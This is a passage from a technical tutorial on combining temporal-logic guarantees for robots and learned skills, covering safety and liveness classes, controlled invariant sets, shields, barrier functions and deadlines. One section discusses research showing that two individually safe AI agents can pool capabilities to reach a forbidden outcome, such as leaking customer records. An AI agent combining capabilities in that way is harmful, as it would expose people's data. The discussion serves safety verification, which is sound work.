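Negation swaps "always" with "at least once", "infinitely often" with "from some moment on", and "and" with "or". Each "or" entry for safety therefore follows from the matching "and" entry for co-safety, and likewise for recurrence and persistence. Liveness has no such partner, because the complement of a liveness property may or may not be live. The complement of F goal, "never at the goal", is not live, but the complement of FG goal, "away from the goal infinitely often", is live.

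The disjunction of two safety properties is also a safety property. A run that violates the disjunction violates both properties. Each violation is certain by some step, so both are certain by the later of the two. A disjunction of infinitely many safety properties may not be a safety property, because there may be no latest step. For example, "never at the charger after step n" is a safety property for each n, but the disjunction over all n is "at the charger only finitely often", which no finite beginning of a run can rule out.

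Co-safety is not preserved under infinite conjunction. For each n, "at the charger at least n times" is a co-safety property, but the conjunction over all n is GF charger, which no finite beginning can establish. GF charger is not an obligation or persistence property either, so the same example explains the "no" entries for all three classes under infinite conjunction.

*Recurrence under "and".* "At the charger infinitely often" and "at the goal infinitely often" combine into a single "infinitely often" property. Manna and Pnueli's construction works like a flag that the robot raises at the charger. When the robot reaches the goal with the flag up, it counts one round trip and lowers the flag. It completes infinitely many round trips exactly when it visits both places infinitely often. For an infinite conjunction, the topological description is more convenient. Each recurrence property is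 an intersection of a numbered list of open sets, and we can merge infinitely many such lists into a single list.

The "or" of two recurrence properties is also a recurrence property. If a run visits the charger or the goal infinitely often, it visits at least one of them infinitely often, so GF charger ∨ GF goal is the same property as GF (charger ∨ goal). The "or" of infinitely many recurrence properties may not be one. For each n, "never at the charger after step n" is a safety property and therefore a recurrence property, but the disjunction over all n is FG ¬charger, which is not a recurrence property.

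*Reactivity.* Suppose that for every whole number k, the robot may make only finitely many charging stops of exactly k steps. For a single k, this is a persistence property, but the conjunction over all k is outside the reactivity class, so no formula of linear temporal logic can express it.

Engineers rarely write infinite specifications by hand, but the infinite columns show how a requirement about the whole future can arise from requirements that can each be settled in finite time. A monitor that watches the robot at work can settle only the finite-time requirements. Amjad and colleagues give two formulas that, in terms of the grid, read "at the goal infinitely often, or at the charger in the next step" and "at the goal infinitely often, or not at the charger in the next step". A monitor can sometimes confirm either one after a single step. Their conjunction is "at the goal infinitely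 often", about which a monitor can never reach a verdict. But if a monitor for each part could still reach a verdict after *every* possible beginning, then so could a monitor for any finite combination of the parts with "and", "or" and "not".

### Why "again and again" stays live

GF charger and GF goal are both live, and so is their conjunction. The same is true of any two live recurrence properties, and even of countably infinitely many. This follows from Baire's theorem, a standard result in topology which implies that a countable intersection of dense open sets of runs is dense.

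The proof builds a run in stages. Each live recurrence property is an intersection of open sets, and each of these sets is dense because it contains the property, which is itself dense. We put the open sets for all the properties into a single list U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, and start from any finite beginning w. Since U₁ is dense, w can be continued into a run in U₁. Since U₁ is open, some finite beginning w₁ of that run, extending w, guarantees membership of U₁ whatever comes later. We extend w₁ in the same way to a w₂ that guarantees membership of U₂, and continue down the list. The beginnings w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on grow into an infinite run that belongs to every set on the list and therefore has every one of the properties.

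For the charger and the goal, the sets on the list are "at the charger at least n times" and "at the goal at least n times". The proof amounts to driving back and forth between the two, since each visit adds to a count that no later step can reduce.

Persistence offers no such progress. A robot that has been parked at the goal for a thousand steps may still leave, so those steps don't settle whether FG goal holds. Two live persistence properties can therefore clash, as FG goal and FG ¬goal do. A clash needs only one persistence property, since GF goal and FG ¬goal are both live but are complements of each other. Some pairs that include a persistence property don't clash. For example, F charger ∧ FG goal is live because the robot can visit the charger and then park at the goal. In general, the conjunction of a live co-safety property and any liveness property is live, because the robot can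 satisfy the co-safety property in finite time and then continue in a way that satisfies the other.

A property can benefit from Baire's theorem without being a recurrence property, as long as it contains a countable intersection of dense open sets. Topologists call such a property *co-meager*, or "large". *Defining fairness in reactive and concurrent systems* identifies the large sets of a system's runs with its fairness properties, such as the assumption that "an action that is available infinitely often is taken infinitely often". This example is a reactivity property. Völzer, Varacca and Kindler (2005), in *Defining Fairness*, note that the class of fairness properties is closed under union and countable intersection. It therefore has the closure under intersection that Plotkin found lacking in liveness, but it excludes FG goal.

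Large sets can also be described by a game, as in *Simple strategies for Banach-Mazur games and fairly correct systems* (2013). Two players take turns extending a finite run by as many states as they like, and one of them wins if the resulting infinite run belongs to the set. The set is large exactly when that player has a winning strategy. If several sets are large, the player can keep the run in all of them by working on each in turn, whatever the opponent does in between.

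A "large" set of runs can have probability zero. For example, suppose a robot in an endless corridor moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4 at each step. The set of runs in which it returns to the start infinitely often is large, because a return is possible after every beginning. But this set has probability zero, because the robot drifts to the right and eventually stops coming back.

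### Recognising safety from the formula

*Safety, Liveness and Fairness in Temporal Logic* (Sistla, 1994) gives a rule for recognising a safety formula from its syntax, without reasoning about limits. Every formula without temporal operators is a safety formula. If f and g are safety formulas, so are f ∧ g, f ∨ g, X f, G f and "f unless g", which means that f holds until g does, or for ever if g never does. In formulas built this way, "not" may apply only to parts without temporal operators.

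The list excludes "eventually" and the ordinary "until" because they can take a formula out of the class. "No stairwell unless the goal comes first" is a safety property, but ¬hazard U goal also requires a visit to the goal, and no finite beginning of a run can rule out a later visit. The rule does cover "every request gets a response within two steps", which needs only "always", "or" and "next". Without the deadline, that requirement is a recurrence property.

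Sistla also identifies formulas whose only temporal operator is G. Among the safety properties expressible in the logic, they describe exactly those that still hold when observations are repeated or missed. If a run satisfies one of these properties, it still does after any states except the first are deleted. "Never in the stairwell" is such a property, but "Not at the goal unless the charger comes first" is not, because a camera that misses the visit to the charger will make a correct run look like a violation.

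The rule can show that a formula describes a safety property but not that it doesn't, since a formula that contains "eventually" may still describe one. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula describes a safety property is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Sistla shows why this is difficult. For any formula f and any label q that does not occur in f, f ∨ F q is a safety formula exactly when f is true of every run, so a fast test for safety would also be a fast test for logical truth. His test for liveness is slower still, with a running time that is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

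### The same formula on different maps

All these results count every infinite sequence of states as a run. A real robot can produce only some of them, and a property's class may change when only those are counted. At the one-way fork, "eventually x" is a liveness property by the general definition, but a robot that has turned right can no longer reach x. *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* uses a relative version of liveness, in which every beginning the system can produce must have a continuation that satisfies the property and that the system can also produce. "Eventually x" fails this test at the fork. Relative to the fork's two runs, it is a safety property equivalent to "never y".

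Closure therefore determines which class a combined task belongs to, but not whether any policy can satisfy it. "Visit x again and again" and "visit y again and again" are live recurrence properties, and by Baire's theorem so is their conjunction, yet neither of the fork's runs satisfies the conjunction. The same problem arises in *Automated Synthesis of Controllers for Search and Rescue from Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wiltsche, 2018), where robots must visit every location in a search area repeatedly. A controller for this task can exist only if the robot can get from every location to every other. A door that opens from only one side can make the task impossible, even though the formula is still a live recurrence property.

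## "Never enter a hazard": when safe skills combine safely

To keep a "never" guarantee, a skill must avoid the hazard and also every state from which the hazard has become unavoidable. Suppose a cart is rolling along a track towards a drop. At each step it changes its speed by at most one, then moves forward as many cells as its new speed. At speed 4 it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells to stop. If the drop is six cells ahead, the cart is still on the track but can no longer avoid going over.

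In general, a cart moving at speed v, with the drop d cells ahead, can stop in time exactly when d > v(v − 1)/2. The states satisfying this inequality form a *controlled invariant set*, which means that from every state in the set, some action keeps the system inside it. For the cart, braking always does this. If chance or another agent affects what happens, the action must keep the system inside the set whatever the outcome.

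*Invariance Control Synthesis for Switched Systems* (2016) gives a one-step test for controlled invariance. Let Pre(K) be the set of states from which some action leads into K. Then K is controlled invariant if and only if K ⊆ Pre(K). If K also contains no hazard, an engineer can establish a guarantee about infinite runs by checking one step ahead from each state in K.

### The most permissive safe controller

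The union of two controlled invariant sets is also controlled invariant, because the system can follow a policy that stays in whichever set contains its current state. *Geometric control of algebraic systems* (2021) points out that the union of all controlled invariant sets is therefore the largest one. For "never enter a hazard", the winning region is the largest controlled invariant set that contains no hazards. If the sets must have a convenient shape, such as an ellipse, there may be no largest one, because the union of two ellipses is usually not an ellipse.

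For each state in the winning region, the *permitted-action set* contains the actions that are sure to keep the system in the region. When the cart is ten cells from the drop and moving at speed 3, it may brake or hold its speed. It may not accelerate, because that would leave it six cells from the drop at speed 4.

These sets describe every safe policy. A policy that always picks permitted actions never leaves the winning region, while any other action can lead to a state where the environment can force the system into the hazard. Anand and colleagues take this result from *Permissive strategies* by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz (2002) and use it to build their safety templates. In one of their games, the system must avoid position f and can do so from positions a, b, c and d. Forbidding the move from d to e is enough to guarantee this.

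Guarantees of progress may have no such complete description. Bernet and colleagues show that parity games, whose winning conditions include recurrence and persistence, may have no single winning strategy that allows every behaviour allowed by any other winning strategy.

A *shield* is a program that restricts a learned skill to sets of permitted actions. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) distinguishes shields that remove forbidden actions before the skill chooses from shields that replace a forbidden choice afterwards. Both kinds can use the same sets, and if those sets are the most permissive ones, the shield interferes only when it must. Because the sets come from a model of the system rather than from the skill, a shielded agent is safe both during and after learning, as *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) notes. But when safety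 has to hold only with some probability, the shield constructed in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) depends on the order in which permissions are added.

### Switching at any moment

Let K be a controlled invariant set that contains no hazards. For each state s in K, let A(s) be the set of actions whose every outcome lies in K. Suppose several skills each pick an action from A(s) in every state s of K. Then a system that starts in K stays in K forever, no matter how it switches between the skills.

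The proof is by induction. The system starts in K. If it is in K at some step, the active skill picks an action from A(s), so the system is still in K at the next step. This holds whichever skill is active, so the switching can be random, depend on the whole history or be controlled by an adversary.

The condition covers *every* state of K, including states that a skill would never reach by itself. Suppose a patrol skill trained only at speeds up to 2 has never gone over the edge. It then takes over from a faster skill when the cart is seven cells from the drop at speed 4. The only permitted action is to brake, but the patrol skill was not trained on this state and may hold its speed. That would leave the cart three cells from the drop at speed 4, too late to stop. A shield would prevent this by removing the option to hold.

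The skills must also keep the *same* set. If one skill keeps K and another keeps L, the first can safely hand over to the second only in states that belong to both. For example, the fast skill could hand over to the patrol skill after slowing to speed 2 if the patrol skill is safe from every stoppable state at speed 2 or below.

Switching means choosing one skill's action, not averaging the actions of several. If one skill steers left around a pillar and another steers right, the average action may lead straight into the pillar.

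### Avoiding two hazards at once

Two safety guarantees usually permit different sets of actions. Intersecting these sets in each state leaves only the actions that both guarantees permit, as in the five-cell corridor. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* combines shields this way. If the original sets are the most permissive ones, the intersection excludes no policy that satisfies both guarantees.

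Intersection also helps when a robot is unsure where it is. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) computes separate shields for parts of a map. If the robot might be in either the top-left or the top-right quarter, it may take only actions that both quarters' shields permit.

The difficulty is that an intersection can be empty, as at the one-way fork. The conflict can also appear several steps after the decision that caused it. Suppose the fork lies at the end of a one-way lane with three cells:

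- At the dock, the robot can stay or drive to the gate.
- At the gate, it must return to the dock or enter the lane.
- In the lane, it must drive from cell 1 to cell 2 to cell 3, and then turn left to x or right to y, where it stays.

"Never x" forbids only the left turn, and "never y" forbids only the right turn. Both therefore permit the robot to enter the lane, but three steps after leaving the gate it has no move that both permit. The winning region for "never x" is everything except x, and for "never y" it is everything except y. Each region is controlled invariant, but their intersection is not.

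The remedy is to treat a state without a permitted move as a new hazard and compute again. Starting with K₀, the intersection of the two winning regions, each round keeps only the states from which some action stays inside the current set:

Kᵢ₊₁ = Kᵢ ∩ Pre(Kᵢ).

| Set | States in it | Why the last state dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| K₀ | dock, gate, lane 1, lane 2, lane 3 | |
| K₁ | dock, gate, lane 1, lane 2 | lane 3 leads only to x and y |
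| K₂ | dock, gate, lane 1 | lane 2 leads only to lane 3 |
| K₃ | dock, gate | lane 1 leads only to lane 2 |
| K₄ | dock, gate | nothing dropped out, so the set has settled |

The result bans entering the lane, which neither guarantee did by itself. The settled set is the largest controlled invariant set inside the intersection, so it is the winning region for "never x and never y". Without the dock and the gate, the set would have been empty, and no policy could have satisfied both guarantees. In a finite system, every round before the set settles removes at least one state, so the procedure always ends. This procedure is a sound and complete rule for combining safety guarantees, but it needs a model of the system's moves as well as the skills.

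With continuous states, the sets may keep shrinking forever. For example, suppose a balancing robot's tilt doubles at every step, apart from a correction of up to 0.5 in either direction, and must never exceed 1 either way. To stay within a bound r at the next step, the robot's current tilt must be at most (r + 0.5)/2. The bound therefore falls from 1 to 0.75, 0.625, 0.5625 and so on, approaching 0.5 but never reaching it, so every set still contains states from which the tilt will eventually exceed 1.

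Engineers can stop the computation early if they accept an approximate answer. The method in *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) returns either an empty set, which proves that no suitable set exists, or a set that is invariant under slightly relaxed constraints. The method in *Computing Controlled Invariant Sets of Nonlinear Control-Affine Systems* (2023) returns a set that is truly invariant, but an empty answer rules out only invariant sets with some margin. The second approximation is better for a safety guarantee because it may restrict actions more than necessary, but it never certifies a state from which the hazard is unavoidable.

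A robot that can always stay in its current state can combine any number of "never enter" guarantees, as long as it does not start in a forbidden state. This works because every set of states is then controlled invariant, including every intersection. The nine-cell grid is an example, since the robot can stay in any cell. A car on a motorway or a drone in the air has no action that is certain to keep it in place.

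Similar results hold in supervisory control, the branch of control theory that keeps a machine safe by disabling some of its events. *Combined Top-down and Bottom-up Approach to Multilevel Supervisory Control* (2015) notes that specifications never conflict if they are "prefix-closed", meaning that every beginning of an acceptable behaviour is itself acceptable. A machine that halts early still meets such a specification. But *Model Properties for Efficient Synthesis of Nonblocking Modular Supervisors* (2020) warns that when each supervisor must also leave the machine able to finish its task, separate supervisors can block the machine when they act together. Engineers can check for this and, if necessary, add a coordinator that removes the conflict.

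### Control barrier functions and compatibility

For systems with continuous motion, engineers often describe the permitted actions with a *control barrier function*. This is a function h that is at least zero on the set the system should stay in. In each state of that set, there must be an input u, such as a motor command, for which

rate of change of h ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The margin h may shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero. If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.5 per second, a robot 2 metres from the wall may approach it at up to 1 metre per second. At 0.2 metres, the limit is 0.1 metres per second. A *safety filter* takes the command that a skill proposes and finds the nearest one that meets the condition.

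To avoid several hazards, the filter imposes one condition per barrier function. Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025) caution in *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* that there may be no input that meets all the conditions, even when each can be met on its own. The barrier functions are *compatible* in a state if some input meets all the conditions there. The problem is milder for a team of robots with separate motors, because each robot can meet its own conditions independently.

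As an example of incompatibility, suppose two tanks each leak 1 litre per minute and share a pump that delivers 1.5 litres per minute. Neither tank may run dry. The pump can easily keep up with either leak alone, so the level of each tank is a valid barrier function. Let a and b be the two levels in litres, let u be the flow into the first tank, and let α be 0.1 per minute. The conditions are

u − 1 ≥ −0.1a and (1.5 − u) − 1 ≥ −0.1b.

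Adding them cancels u and leaves a + b ≥ 5. If both tanks start with 10 litres, the conditions are compatible at first. But even with the pump at full power, the total falls by half a litre per minute. After 30 minutes it drops below 5 litres and the filter has no solution. No schedule can keep water in both tanks beyond the 40th minute.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) gives the general test. The conditions are compatible in a state exactly when their weighted sum is non-negative for every choice of non-negative weights that cancels the input. For the tanks, equal weights give the limit of 5 litres. The test covers one state at a time, so a lasting guarantee requires compatibility throughout the set, not just at the start.

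They then prove that "box" constraints, which put a lower and an upper limit on each of several quantities, are always compatible if the inputs can steer each quantity independently. For example, if a robot between two walls 4 metres apart is p metres from the left wall and α is 0.5, its velocity must lie between −0.5p and 0.5(4 − p). That range is always 2 metres per second wide, so it is never empty. The tanks' constraints would also always be compatible if there were two independent pumps. However, the proof assumes inputs of unlimited strength, which real pumps and motors don't have. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that computational methods that can account for these limits require more computation.

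Another approach merges the barrier functions into one. Rabiee and Hoagg (2024) use a smooth approximation of the minimum in *A Closed-Form Control for Safety Under Input Constraints*. It never exceeds the true minimum and falls short of it by at most (ln N)/ρ, where N is the number of functions and ρ is a constant the engineer chooses. With two functions and ρ = 10, the shortfall is at most 0.07. The approximation makes the safe set slightly smaller than the intersection, but the merged function must still satisfy a barrier condition. For the two tanks, it fails that condition when the levels are low and equal, because any extra flow to one tank reduces the flow to the other.

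Unions are easier. Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, combine several small safe sets, each with its own controller, into one larger set. The union is controlled invariant without further conditions, and a controller that switches abruptly between the sets can keep the system inside it. For a filter whose commands vary smoothly, they assume that the barrier functions are compatible wherever the sets overlap. In their simulation, a satellite with weak actuators must keep its heat shield pointed within a fixed angle while following a path near the edge of the permitted region. It can reach the edge with five overlapping safe sets but not with one.

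Compatibility also matters when one controller gives commands to another. A planner may use a simplified model of a robot while a second controller makes the real robot follow the plan. Ames, Moeller and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safety of Layered Control Systems via Control Barrier Morphisms* that barrier functions for the layers yield one for the whole system if they agree at the interface. Let b be the safety margin and V a measure of how badly the robot is following the plan. Tracking errors can reduce the margin at a rate of up to γV. If V decays at a rate λ greater than α, the combined barrier function is (λ − α)b − γV. With λ = 3, α = 1 and γ = 1, the robot is safe if b is at least V/2 at the start. A safe plan therefore doesn't guarantee safety for a robot that starts close to a hazard and far off course.

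### When safety depends on the past

Some safety properties cannot be checked from the robot's position alone. Suppose a robot must never use more than 10 units of energy in a shift, and each of two skills uses 6. Each skill stays within the limit if it starts with all 10 units available, but running one after the other uses 12.

The solution is to include the remaining budget in the state. On the nine-cell grid, with budgets from 0 to 10, this gives 9 × 11 = 99 states. The second skill now needs at least 6 units to start, and the first leaves only 4, so the handover check correctly fails. A shield could instead let the second skill start and then block any action that would use more than the remaining budget. If stopping uses none of the budget, the robot would stay within its budget but stop before finishing the second task.

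The property "never a, or never b" causes a similar problem. It is a safety property because it is a disjunction of two safety properties. Suppose a hospital's cleaning robot may enter the isolation ward or the nursery during a shift, but not both. One skill cleans the ward and never enters the nursery, and another cleans the nursery and never enters the ward. Every run of either skill satisfies the property, but switching from one skill to the other violates it.

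A small memory can express this rule, which a set of forbidden rooms cannot do without banning the ward or the nursery outright. The memory records whether the robot has entered neither room, only the ward, only the nursery, or both. "Both" becomes the hazard, so after a visit to the ward, every action that leads into the nursery is forbidden. The memory must persist when the robot switches skills. If each skill resets its own memory on starting, the nursery skill has no record of the earlier visit to the ward.

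The switching result holds again once the state includes the memory. The shields in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) work this way, determining the permitted actions from the shield's observations and a memory state. The paper calls a shield *non-blocking* if there is a permitted action at the start and every permitted action leads only to situations that also have one. Repeated shrinking produces this same condition for pairs of a state and a memory.

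### When combination adds capabilities

Switching between skills does not give a robot any new actions, but combining agents can. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves that two agents can sometimes reach a forbidden capability together even if neither can reach it alone. In Spera's model, an agent starts with a set of capabilities and gains others through rules of the form "these capabilities together give that one". The agent is safe if no sequence of rules leads to a forbidden capability.

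The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden one, f, and one rule: u₁ and u₂ together give f. An agent with only u₁ cannot reach f, and neither can an agent with only u₂, but the two agents together can. For instance, if one agent can read customer records and another can send emails outside the company, together they could leak the records. This can happen only if some rule requires more than one capability, because otherwise one of the agents could already reach anything the pair could.

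Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and presents its application to AI agents as the contribution. In 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks of tool-using agents, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that such rules are common, but it does not show how often they lead to anything forbidden. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) likewise proves that two agents that are safe in isolation can become unsafe once one can message the other.

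Spera draws a broad conclusion from this theorem, that any architecture that validates its components individually and then combines them "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety". The switching result is a counterexample, because if each skill individually passes a check against the permitted-action sets of one controlled invariant set, every way of switching between the skills is safe.

The two results are consistent because they concern different kinds of guarantee. Spera's agents are safe only if nobody supplies the missing capability. An agent can stay inside a controlled invariant set whatever its environment does, and each agent's environment includes the other agent. The email agent would have failed its check if the check had allowed for someone else providing customer records.

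Whether extra actions preserve safety also depends on who gains them. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (2023) shows that a controlled invariant set remains one if the controller gains inputs or the environment loses some. The controller can ignore its new inputs and act as before. If the environment gains inputs, the guarantee may fail.

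Spera's definition of safety is also stricter, since it requires that the agents be unable to reach f whatever they do. A controlled invariant set requires only that they can avoid f and that their policies do so. For example, if a shared shield blocks external emails once either agent has read customer records, the pair can keep both capabilities without leaking the records.

Spera's theorem does show that certificates issued to agents in isolation may not hold once the agents pool their capabilities. The paper offers a check, which a provisional patent covers. The check uses a list of the *minimal unsafe sets*, the smallest combinations of capabilities that lead to something forbidden. A group of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when their pooled capabilities include one of these sets, such as {u₁, u₂} in the example. Compiling the list can take a lot of computation, but checking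 a new group against it is quick.

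## "Eventually succeed": why progress guarantees break, and what deadlines repair

When skills all keep the system inside the same controlled invariant set, switching between them at any moment preserves a "never" guarantee. Switching can still break an "eventually" guarantee, as it did when the robot alternated between two skills in the five-cell corridor.

### Invariants and ranking functions

The switching proof for "never" assumes that a violation happens at a definite step, and that whether a step can leave the invariant set depends only on the current state and action, not on which skill chose the action. The first assumption is false for "eventually", so checking single steps against an invariant is not enough. Alpern and Schneider point out that a liveness proof instead needs a measure that keeps falling but cannot fall forever.

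Such a measure is a *ranking function*, the countdown from Pnueli's proofs. If the countdown starts at 10, the skill reaches the goal within 10 steps. If outcomes are random, the countdown only needs to fall by some fixed amount on average. On the nine-cell grid, the robot starts four moves from the goal and each attempted move lowers the distance by 0.8 on average, so it reaches the goal in an expected 4/0.8 = 5 steps.

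Several skills can share an invariant, but a ranking function usually measures one skill's progress towards one goal, and another skill's steps may raise it. Progress survives switching if all the skills lower the same ranking function, as when a fast and a slow driving skill both head for the same door. It also survives if no skill raises another's ranking function and each skill gets enough turns. Suppose a robot has to unload two crates, which take 5 and 8 steps, and working on one doesn't affect the other. The robot finishes both within 13 steps however it divides its time, provided it never idles.

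### Two goals on a line

Now suppose the skills do undo each other's progress. A robot stands at position 0 on a line from −10 to 10. Goal a is at the far left and goal b at the far right. One skill always moves left and the other always right, so each reaches its own goal in 10 steps.

At position x, the distance to a is 10 + x and the distance to b is 10 − x. The two distances always add up to 20, so every step that lowers one ranking function raises the other by the same amount. What the robot achieves depends entirely on how it switches:

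| Switching rule | Steps until the robot has visited both goals |
|---|---|
| One step left, one step right, and so on | never |
| Nine steps left, nine steps right, and so on | never |
| Alternating turns of 1, 2, 3, 4, … steps | 210 |
| A fair coin chooses the skill at every step | 520 on average |
| Left until the robot reaches a, then right until it reaches b | 30 |

Giving both skills an equal share of the time does not help if every turn is too short for the skill to finish. Making the turns longer and longer does work, because one is eventually long enough. Choosing between the skills by coin toss reaches both goals with probability one, but slowly. The robot needs 100 steps on average to reach one end and another 420 to cross to the other, and these averages grow roughly with the square of the line's length.

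Finishing one skill before starting the other is the fastest rule, but it works only if b is still reachable from a. Running the leftward skill first therefore requires a ranking function for b that covers position −10 as well as the robot's starting position.

### Putting off the goal for ever

Even without switching, a single skill can fail to make progress if it chooses actions by their value. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) gives an example with two states, 0 and 1. At each step the agent chooses which state to be in next, and its task is to reach state 1 eventually. Success scores 1 and failure scores 0.

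The value of an action is the best score the agent can still achieve after taking it. Moving to state 1 has value 1 because it succeeds at once. Staying in state 0 also has value 1, because the agent can still move to state 1 at the next step. An agent that always picks a best-valued action may therefore stay in state 0 forever and score 0, even though every choice it made had the highest possible value.

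This cannot happen with a task of the form "always q", for which So and colleagues prove that picking a best-valued action at every step is optimal. If a step made a violation unavoidable, the value would drop at that step, so an agent that never accepts a drop never violates the task.

Discounting later success is a common remedy for postponement. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to state 1 now is worth 0.9 and moving one step later is worth only 0.81, so the agent moves at once. But discounting can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut that works with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves it stuck, or wait at a door that opens with probability r at each step. Waiting succeeds with probability one, so it is the better way to satisfy "eventually". With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortcut is worth 0.79. Waiting is worth 0.91 if r is 0.1, but only 0.50 if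 r is 0.01. When the door is slow, the shortcut scores higher despite its 20% chance of failure.

A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this case but fail for an even slower door. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the problem is general. They describe a small environment in which every choice of discounted rewards, even rewards that depend on the whole history, fails for some transition probabilities, because a policy can earn the highest expected reward without being an optimal way to reach the goal. A learner does not know the probabilities in advance, so it cannot choose the rewards to suit them.

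So and colleagues use a timer instead. They find the shortest time in which the agent can achieve the best score, and the agent then chooses actions that achieve it before the timer runs out. In the two-state example this time is one step, so staying in state 0 now counts as failure. Their proof covers deterministic systems whose basic conditions take finitely many values. It extends to many nested formulas because the value of such a formula can be broken down into the values of simpler ones.

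### Keeping success possible is not enough

The same values can be used to filter the actions of a skill trained for another purpose. The filter allows an action if the agent can still satisfy the specification afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with one with the highest value. If success is possible at the start, it remains possible at every later step, as So and colleagues prove, but the agent may still never succeed. In the two-state example, the filter never intervenes, however long the agent stays in state 0. It enforces only the safety half of the task, "never make the goal unreachable", and leaves the liveness half to the skill.

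So and colleagues then prove that the filter does ensure success for any formula that is sure to be satisfied as long as each step keeps satisfaction possible. A formula meets this condition if it contains no "until", or if every "until" has a time limit. "Eventually" counts as an "until" here. If the agent has to reach state 1 within five steps, the filter lets it stay in state 0 for four steps and then moves it to state 1.

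One demonstration of the filter uses two agents on a grid. The agents must fetch gear and enter a worksite within 60 steps, keep returning to some wood and a saw, get a key before going through any doors, avoid walls, and stay exactly two cells apart. One agent's own policy instead goes for coffee in one run and tea in the other. The filter for the full specification steered the pair through the whole task in both runs. A filter for the safety requirements alone kept them safe, but the two policies blocked each other and the task failed. On a small drone with a similar task, the safety filter again prevented accidents, but only the full filter completed the task.

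These runs clearly show the difference between safety and success, but the theorem does not fully explain the successes. Both specifications require repeated visits to the wood and the saw but set no time limit for those visits. With a different skill, the same filter could, in principle, postpone them forever.

Engineers in supervisory control have long drawn the same distinction between a system that can still finish and one that will. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) defines a system as *non-blocking* if it can reach a goal state from every state it may enter, and as live if it is sure to return to goal states infinitely often. Ware and Malik, in *Supervisory Control with Progressive Events*, show that automatically built controllers can be non-blocking and still behave in undesirable ways. They let the engineer mark some events as "progressive"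 to specify how the controller should complete its task.

Bernet and colleagues showed for parity games that progress may have no counterpart to permitted-action sets. Majumdar and Schmuck (2020), in *Supervisory Controller Synthesis for Non-terminating Processes is an Obliging Game*, note that a unique most permissive controller exists for processes that end, but not in general for processes that run forever. In the two-state example, for instance, one controller allows one step of delay before it forces the move to state 1, another allows two steps, and so on. Each is more permissive than the one before, so none is the most permissive. A controller that allowed everything any of them allows would never force the move.

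Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, nevertheless build a shield that enforces progress. It uses the strategy templates from their earlier work, which mark groups of moves that the robot must keep taking. A counter rises by one each time the robot passes up such a move and resets to zero when the robot takes it. The shield multiplies the count by γ, a number the engineer chooses, adds the result to the move's probability, and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It then removes any move whose probability is no higher than a threshold θ.

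Suppose a learned policy takes the required move with probability 0.2 and another action with probability 0.8, and that γ and θ are both 0.1. After the robot has missed ten opportunities to make the move, the move's probability is (0.2 + 1)/2 = 0.6. After 70 missed opportunities, the other action's probability has fallen to 0.8/8 = 0.1, so the shield removes it and the robot has to make the required move. With γ at 0.5, this takes only 14 missed opportunities. The shield therefore imposes a deadline, counted in missed opportunities instead of steps.

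Anand and colleagues prove that every shielded run that starts in the winning region satisfies the specification, either surely or almost surely, depending on how the engineer builds the template. The shield needs a map of the possible transitions but not their probabilities. Small values of γ and θ keep the robot close to its original behaviour over any fixed number of steps, but allow longer delays.

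### What a deadline changes

"At the goal within N steps" is a safety property because any violation can be detected by step N, and a co-safety property because any success can also be detected by then. Properties that are always decided within some fixed number of steps are called *finitary*.

Finite combinations of finitary properties using "and", "or" and "not" are also finitary, because every property in the combination is decided by the latest deadline. "At the goal within 5 steps and at the charger within 8" is decided by step 8. The negation of "at the goal within 5 steps" is "away from the goal through step 5", which is decided by step 5. Infinite combinations may not be finitary. "Within one step, or within two, or within three, and so on without end" means "eventually", which has no deadline.

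A deadline turns a progress requirement into a safety requirement. An engineer can add the remaining time to the state, treat running out of time before reaching the goal as a hazard, and compute permitted-action sets as before. On the line, a robot at position x with t steps left can still reach a if and only if 10 + x ≤ t. Any policy that keeps this inequality true until the robot reaches a will get it there on time, however much the robot delays along the way.

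But two deadlines can conflict even when each is achievable on its own. Suppose the robot on the line must visit both goals within 30 steps. It can do so only by going straight to one end and then straight to the other. If it alternates between the skills, it is back at position 0 after two steps, and the remaining 28 are too few to visit both ends. Each deadline is still easy to meet on its own, so permitted-action sets computed separately for the two deadlines let the alternation continue. The conflict appears only when 10 steps remain and one deadline requires a move left while the other requires a move right. Computing the permitted actions for both deadlines together rules out turning back after the first step.

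Deadlines add up in a sequence. If the first skill always stops within N₁ steps, in a state from which the second skill always succeeds within N₂ steps, the sequence succeeds within N₁ + N₂ steps. The second bound must hold from every state where the first skill can stop. On the line, a and b are each 10 steps from the start but 20 steps from each other, so going to a and then to b takes 10 + 20 = 30 steps, rather than the 20 you would get by adding their distances from the start.

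When outcomes depend on chance, adding a deadline gives the guarantee a definite time but lowers its probability. On the nine-cell grid, the robot eventually reaches the goal with probability one, but reaches it within seven steps with probability only 0.967.

In return, an engineer can test the guarantee. A trial of "at the goal within seven steps" succeeds or fails within seven steps, while a trial of an unbounded "eventually" or "never" may run forever without a result.

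### What a learner can guarantee after finitely many trials

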